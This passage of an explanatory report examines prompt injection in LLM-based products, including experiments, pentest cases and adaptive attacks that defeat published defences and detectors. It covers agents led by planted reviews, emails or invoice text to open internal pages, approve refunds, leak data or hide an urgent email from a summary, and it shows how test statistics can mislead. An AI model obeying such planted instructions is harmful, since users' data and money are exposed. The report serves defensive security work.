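Prompt injection is a new problem with no complete repair, but the flaws in the advisories are mostly old ones because they concern a different part of the product. Injection lets an outsider influence what the model writes. Other software then uses that text, perhaps as a database query, a web page or a command, and familiar errors in that software often determine the damage. A CWE entry records the coding error but not the route through the model, which is why Shifat and colleagues recommend using the CWE and OWASP lists together. Microsoft's red team had earlier made a similar point, writing that language models make existing security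 risks worse.

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, August 2026) traces this route for eight classic web flaws. Researchers had already documented five of them in systems with language models, and the paper constructs the other three by analogy.

SQL injection is one of the documented five. An old remedy, parameterised queries, works only if the developer writes the command. If a chatbot turns a visitor's question into a database query, the model writes the whole command, and there may be no separate slots for the visitor's text. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend limiting what the database will accept, for example by giving the chatbot an account that can read only certain tables and can't change anything.

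They ran experiments on one of the three constructed flaws, server-side request forgery, which is the type of flaw that Microsoft's red team found in a video application. Their test application, TicketOracle, answers questions about concerts. Its model has one tool, which opens any web address it receives. The machine that runs the application also hosts administrative pages that the tool can reach but outsiders can't. An attacker could therefore read users' records or delete their accounts by asking the chatbot to open those pages.

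The researchers tried four direct attacks, ten times each, on each of seven models. They then added a list of permitted addresses to the system prompt, with an order to refuse all others. This stopped every direct attack, so they planted an instruction in a concert review and had an ordinary user ask about the concert.

| Model | Direct attacks, original prompt (of 40) | Planted review, stronger prompt (of 10) |
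|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 |

The surrounding software was the same in every row, so whether an attack succeeded depended on the choice of model. The software determined what a successful attack could do, because its administrative pages required no password.

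A planted review had worked on Llama six times out of ten with the original prompt. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the stronger prompt amplified the attack on this model. But they had also rewritten the review to claim that the list of permitted addresses had changed, and the new wording could explain the increase. In either case, enforcing the same list in the tool's code would have blocked the address.

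These are small tests of one deliberately vulnerable application. The researchers also ran each set of ten attempts in a single conversation, so an early refusal may have made later ones more likely. Such a test can mislead. For example, GPT-5.2 resisted every attack on TicketOracle but acted on the false notices used by Wu and colleagues in 58 of 80 trials.

### What a seller of security tests reports

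Paid testers can examine private business systems that academic researchers seldom see. According to Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026), the consultancy completed more than 100 assessments of systems with generative AI components in 2025 and "frequently discovered" prompt injection. Kroll sells these assessments, so it benefits if companies believe the problem is common and they need outside help.

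The article doesn't give the share of systems with serious findings or the share of findings that clients fixed, so "frequently" could mean a third of the systems or nearly all of them. Kroll's clients may also differ from other companies. They may be more careful than average, since they paid for a test, or they may have ordered one because their products were unusually risky.

An online pharmacy had put a filter in front of a chatbot that answered questions about medicines. Kroll's testers got past the filter and made the chatbot give inaccurate drug information. The attack needed no powerful tool, because a false answer about a medicine can itself be harmful.

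### Products missing from the counts

A count of advisories and a consultant's experience both leave out products that nobody has examined and flaws that nobody has reported. A count like that of Shifat and colleagues would also miss the three flaws that Guan reported, because none of them led to an advisory. Companies that repair flaws on their own servers often have little reason to publish a notice, since their customers don't have to install anything.

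A package with many advisories may be badly written, or it may have attracted more researchers. To calculate how often packages of this kind have flaws, Shifat and colleagues would also need to know how many had no advisory and how thoroughly anyone had checked them. Wu and colleagues have a known total of 63 applications, but all of them handle email, where agents are most exposed to text from strangers. Their result would be a poor estimate for a product that reads only a company's own manuals. None of these sources measures how often criminals exploit the flaws.

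### Typical findings, in order

Four findings recur in the design of the products themselves. The advisory study supports the order of the first two, since it counted 20 cases of excessive agency and 12 of unsafe handling of output. It has no separate category for the other two, so their places in the order are a judgement based on published cases.

1. Excess permissions are the commonest. One of Kroll's retail clients had an application that read photographs of receipts and could issue refunds by itself. Kroll's testers laid text over the image of an invoice, and the application approved the refund immediately instead of sending it to an employee. The retailer could have limited the loss by requiring an employee to approve any refund above a small sum.

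2. Unchecked model output comes next. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an attack that Rehberger demonstrated on DeepSeek's chat service. The prompt contained a script in encoded form, and the model decoded it as part of its answer. The page treated the answer as web code, so the browser ran the script, which could read the token that kept the user logged in. DeepSeek could have prevented this by displaying the answer as plain text, even if the model still decoded the script.

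3. Open routes for sending data out turn a misled model into a leak. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the email applications sent the billing message to an address that the user had never approved. Software that allowed mail only to the user's existing contacts would have blocked that address, though the agent could still have sent phishing emails to those contacts.

4. Weak separation between users' data can expose many people through one chatbot. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cite a shop's public chatbot that looked up orders by number without checking who was asking. The numbers followed a predictable pattern, so the researcher who found the flaw could request other customers' orders and receive their email addresses and delivery details. The prompts were ordinary questions about an order. The shop needed to make the lookup return only orders that belonged to the person logged in, the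 same check that any web page showing orders requires.

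## Why a team can call a system finished before it has been attacked

The developers of the shop's chatbot could have tried it with a hundred order numbers and received the right order every time. To find the flaw, a tester had to ask for someone else's order, which honest customers seldom do. A team can therefore test a product thoroughly, believe it is finished, and still release it with a flaw that an attacker finds quickly.

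### Ordinary inputs and the worst input

An acceptance test checks whether a product does its job on the inputs users are likely to give it. For the mail assistant, the developer might collect 1,000 office emails, have the assistant summarize them, and count the good summaries. If 990 are good, the team can expect about one poor summary in a hundred and decide whether customers will tolerate that.

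That figure is an average over ordinary email, but an attacker can choose which email to send. They need only one that makes the assistant search the archive and send out what it finds. Testing another 10,000 ordinary emails would make the average more precise but reveal almost nothing about that one, because ordinary senders don't write it.

An acceptance test can also miss an attack that succeeds during the test. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a public competition in which 464 people attacked agents built on 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, participants had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the final answer. In one, a user asks for her urgent emails. Text planted in a marketing message makes the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out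 of the summary. A tester who checked only whether the summary read well would have passed the agent.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the team does attack its product 100 times and every attempt fails. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, the chance that all 100 attempts fail and the test finds nothing is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

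The same formula gives the range of attack success rates that remain plausible after every attack in a test has failed. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which all the attacks would fail 5% of the time. For 100 attempts, solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a limit of about 3%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately the same limit. To support a claim that attacks succeed less than 0.1% of the time, a team would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

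An attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is about 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87).

| True success rate per attempt | Chance that 100 test attacks all fail | Chance that at least one of 200 real attacks succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 63% |
| 1% | 37% | 87% |
| 3% | 5% | 99.8% |

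Rates this low are realistic. In the competition, participants made about 272,000 attempts, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants had not run out of working attacks when the competition ended. However, they could read the preceding conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers often lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that give the agent a single turn to respond.

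### Retests after a fix

In the earlier example, a planted email makes the mail assistant leak data in one run out of five. The developer changes the system prompt, and a tester sends the email ten more times without a leak. If the change had done nothing, ten clean runs would still occur about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). The tester needs 14 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%.

Fourteen clean runs are enough to show that the change lowered the attack's success rate, but the rate may still be too high. If the change cut it from 20% to 2%, the system would pass a 14-run retest about three times in four, yet an attacker who could try 200 times would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The number of runs in a retest should therefore depend on the success rate the team is prepared to accept. A limit of 1% requires about 300 clean runs.

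A fix in ordinary code, such as an allowlist, doesn't need 300 test runs, because it gives the same result for a given address every time. The tester still needs to try other ways of writing the address, since one such variant got past Perplexity's first block on local files in Comet.

### When attempts are not independent

These calculations assume that attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success. A hundred runs of one planted email don't meet that assumption as a test of injection in general, because they all use the same wording. They may show that this email rarely works, but an email with different wording could work half the time.

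Attack success rates can differ widely within one test. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, describes attacks with five different goals. On a single attempt, they succeeded 57% of the time on average, and when the researchers tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, 25 attempts at each goal would almost certainly have achieved all five, so at least one goal must have been far harder to achieve than the average suggests.

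Adaptive attackers violate the assumption in a more dangerous way, because their chance of success can rise as they learn from failed attempts. A hundred failed attacks from a fixed list support the 3% limit only for similar attacks, and set no limit for an attacker who keeps revising the attack.

### Experiments with adaptive attackers

CAISI compared new attacks with existing ones on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a simulated office with invented tasks. The model had ranked among the best at resisting injection attacks in benchmarks, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model on some of the tasks and tested them on others they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, including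 a bank, although nobody had designed them for those settings.

Nine months later, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, applied the same idea to 12 published defences against injection or jailbreaking. In their original evaluations, most of these defences had attack success rates near zero. The researchers' automated attackers repeatedly generated texts, scored the system's responses, and revised the most promising versions. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

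Two of the defences work through the prompt: Spotlighting, which Microsoft uses, and a method that repeats the user's request after the outside text. Fixed attacks had succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against a model trained to resist injections, it raised the success rate from 2% to 96%. Three of four separate detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71%. The UC Berkeley method that puts instructions and data into separate formats failed in every case the researchers tried, although the attacker's goal there was only to make the model print a chosen phrase.

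Developers had built or tuned many of these defences on examples of known attacks, so good results on similar examples were unsurprising. The new attacks often presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before finishing the user's task. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively broke every one.

These attackers had a lot of computing power, and some could see a detector's confidence score, which a stranger writing to the office manager could not. Nasr and colleagues also tested each defence on its own benchmark, so their figures can't be used to rank the defences. But the figures do show that a defence can have a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks and still give almost no protection against a determined attacker.

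Later tests found the same gap, though not always as wide. According to *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), some of the strongest defences on fixed tests let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks on a small model. *PIArena* (2026) reports that defences that did well on one benchmark often failed on others, even against attacks that were not adapted to them.

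Attacks collected in public competitions succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, so by autumn 2026 a developer could have concluded that newer models were no longer vulnerable to prompt injection. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested that conclusion in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, using 100 invented scenarios in which the attacker had to make an agent perform a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. They chose harmless actions because a model might refuse a harmful one even if it would otherwise follow injected instructions. The attacker was a group of 16 agents that shared notes and could together test up to 320 injections per scenario.

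The result for Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model tested, depended on which model attacked it. Three weaker Gemini models, used as attackers, failed in all 100 scenarios within 150 attempts. When Argon ran the attack, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 by the end of the full budget. A team that used one of the weaker attackers would have reported perfect resistance, and one that used Argon but stopped at 150 attempts would have missed 21 of the 34 scenarios in which the attack eventually succeeded.

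The researchers switched off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models, so these figures don't describe a finished product. In a smaller test, they left those defences on around an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash. Their attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios with at most 25 attempts at each, while an existing public tool succeeded in 2.

Some defences held up better because they didn't depend on the model recognising an attack. *AutoDojo* (2026) explains that rewording an injection doesn't help against software that tracks where data came from, provided its developers have written the right rules. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code that checked each answer before the user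 saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. By the rule of three, that suggests a leak rate below 0.02% for this attacker and these secrets. The figure doesn't extend to every filter, since Copilot's link filter was also ordinary code and missed the links in EchoLeak.

### Reviews at the end of development

A team that knew all this could still skip adaptive attacks or ignore their results. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI systems or did closely related work. They found that red teaming often started late, in 11 cases after the software had been built and in four just before release.

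A serious finding at that stage can force a redesign and delay the launch, so managers have a reason not to want one. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the testers should let the defending team win. Another said his team attacked a weather forecasting product, reached its internal controls and paused its sensors. The defenders had no way to repair the flaw, and the company's leaders angrily ordered the testers to stop.

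Testers may also lack the standing to press their case. One government project assigned six junior testers to face seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Some testers could look only for problems on a list they were given. One manager told testers to avoid attacks already described online, assuming the engineers had fixed them, though a retest could have checked this.

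The interviews show that late reviews and pressure on testers are real causes, but not how common either is. More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience, several were university researchers, and most of the work concerned harmful content rather than injection. Ren and colleagues didn't trace any particular injection flaw to a late review.

### Surveys of testing before deployment

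In the survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, 64% of organisations said they assessed the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. This included 40% that reviewed their tools periodically and 24% that assessed them only once. About a third had no process at all.

*Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* asked whether the organisation had "a process in place" to assess the tools. A company could truthfully answer yes if an employee read the supplier's security documents or sent the supplier a questionnaire. The figures don't show how many organisations attacked a tool, or how many used an attacker that adapted. They also describe organisations deploying AI tools, and many of these organisations presumably bought the tools, so the figures are only indirect evidence about the teams that build products.

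### Causes with less evidence

The effect of launch deadlines is partly documented. Some of the pressure that testers described to Ren and colleagues came from deadlines, and the World Economic Forum says that the push to adopt new AI features often outpaces security readiness. Poireault quotes OWASP's Ariel Fogel as saying that most organisations deploy agents "faster than they can govern them". The last two are informed opinions, and neither comes with a measurement of how often a deadline cut a test short.

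Features added after a review are a documented risk, but it is harder to show that they caused a particular flaw. Changes made after a one-off assessment go unexamined, which could affect the 24% of organisations that assess their tools only once. In the cases described earlier, Cline added an agent to its own build system without a security review, while a late change is only one possible explanation for Comet's flaw.

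One plausible reason is that nobody takes responsibility for the model's behaviour. Product engineers can repair a send tool, but they usually can't retrain a model that another company supplies. If the model follows a planted instruction, the engineers may see that as the supplier's problem, while the supplier may blame the permissions the engineers gave the tool. Anthropic initially rejected the report on the file-upload flaw on the grounds that it was a model safety issue, which fits this explanation but is only one case.

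Another plausible reason is that the team trusts the model's supplier too much. Some trust is reasonable, because the choice of model affects how often attacks succeed. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attack success rates differed sharply between models and didn't consistently follow the models' general ability. A team that chose a model for its skill could therefore end up with one that is easy to mislead. Kurakin and colleagues found that three capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each resisted the strongest attacker in only one scenario out of 100. Even an accurate attack success rate from the supplier doesn't cover the tools and data that a product adds.

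### The case for releasing with a known risk

If developers can't eliminate injection, no test can prove that a product is finished. Nasr and colleagues write that experiments can never prove a defence robust, and that the most evaluators can do is try as hard as possible to break it and fail. Requiring proof of safety before release would therefore keep every agent that reads outside text off the market, including many whose benefits outweigh the likely harm.

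On this view, developers should spend less effort on trying to prove that an injection will fail and more on limiting what it can do. Fogel recommends monitoring that works as fast as the agent, a way to stop it immediately, and short-lived credentials. A survey of agent research, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), adds independent checks on an agent's plans before it carries them out. A US government notice in the Federal Register (2026) reports that some organisations already apply the principle of least privilege to their agents.

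A team can reasonably call a mail assistant finished before it has been attacked if the design limits what a successful injection can do. Suppose attackers send 10,000 planted emails and 1% of them mislead the model. If the assistant can search the archive and send mail, its developer should expect about 100 leaks. If it can read only unread messages and display plain text, the same injections might produce 100 false summaries, but the assistant couldn't send the mail to anyone. A developer could defend releasing this second version even though its model is just as easy to mislead.

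The developer should judge each kind of harm separately. CAISI's 57% average attack success rate covered goals as different as sending a harmless email and running a malicious program. A low rate might be acceptable for the email but not for the program.

When a developer accepts the risk of injection and releases a product, the customers suffer most of the loss from an attack, and many of them can't judge a warning about injection. Monitoring may also detect an attack only after the data has been stolen. Release is therefore easiest to justify when the limits on the product would hold even if the model followed every planted instruction, and hardest to justify when safety depends on users noticing something odd.

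### Telling a decision from an oversight

After an incident, any team can claim that it had accepted the risk. If it really had, someone should be able to produce a record from before the release that states:

- which harms the team expected and who would suffer them
- who attacked the product, how many attempts they made, and whether they revised attacks that failed
- which limits would hold even if the model followed an attacker's instructions
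- who accepted the remaining risk, and whether that person could have delayed the release
- what the team told users
- which events would reopen the decision, such as a new tool, a new model or a credible report

If nobody asked these questions, the release was an oversight, even if the team sincerely believed in the product. Anthropic's warnings about Cowork suggest that it knowingly accepted the general risk of injection, but no public record shows that anyone made the same decision about the upload route, which had already been reported to the company.

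The record should also claim no more than the tests support. For example, *RAISED* (2026), which presents a way to train agents to resist injections, reports an adaptive attack on its own defence that failed because the software running the attack never received a useful signal about how to improve. The paper states that this failure does not show the defence is strong, and it claims resistance only to fixed attacks.

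A team also has to revisit the decision, because a stronger attacker can make an old test result obsolete. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed now recurs, with six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection, the company behind the Beam model, and other AI developers are also co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty for indirect injections that work against agents in the software their users actually run.
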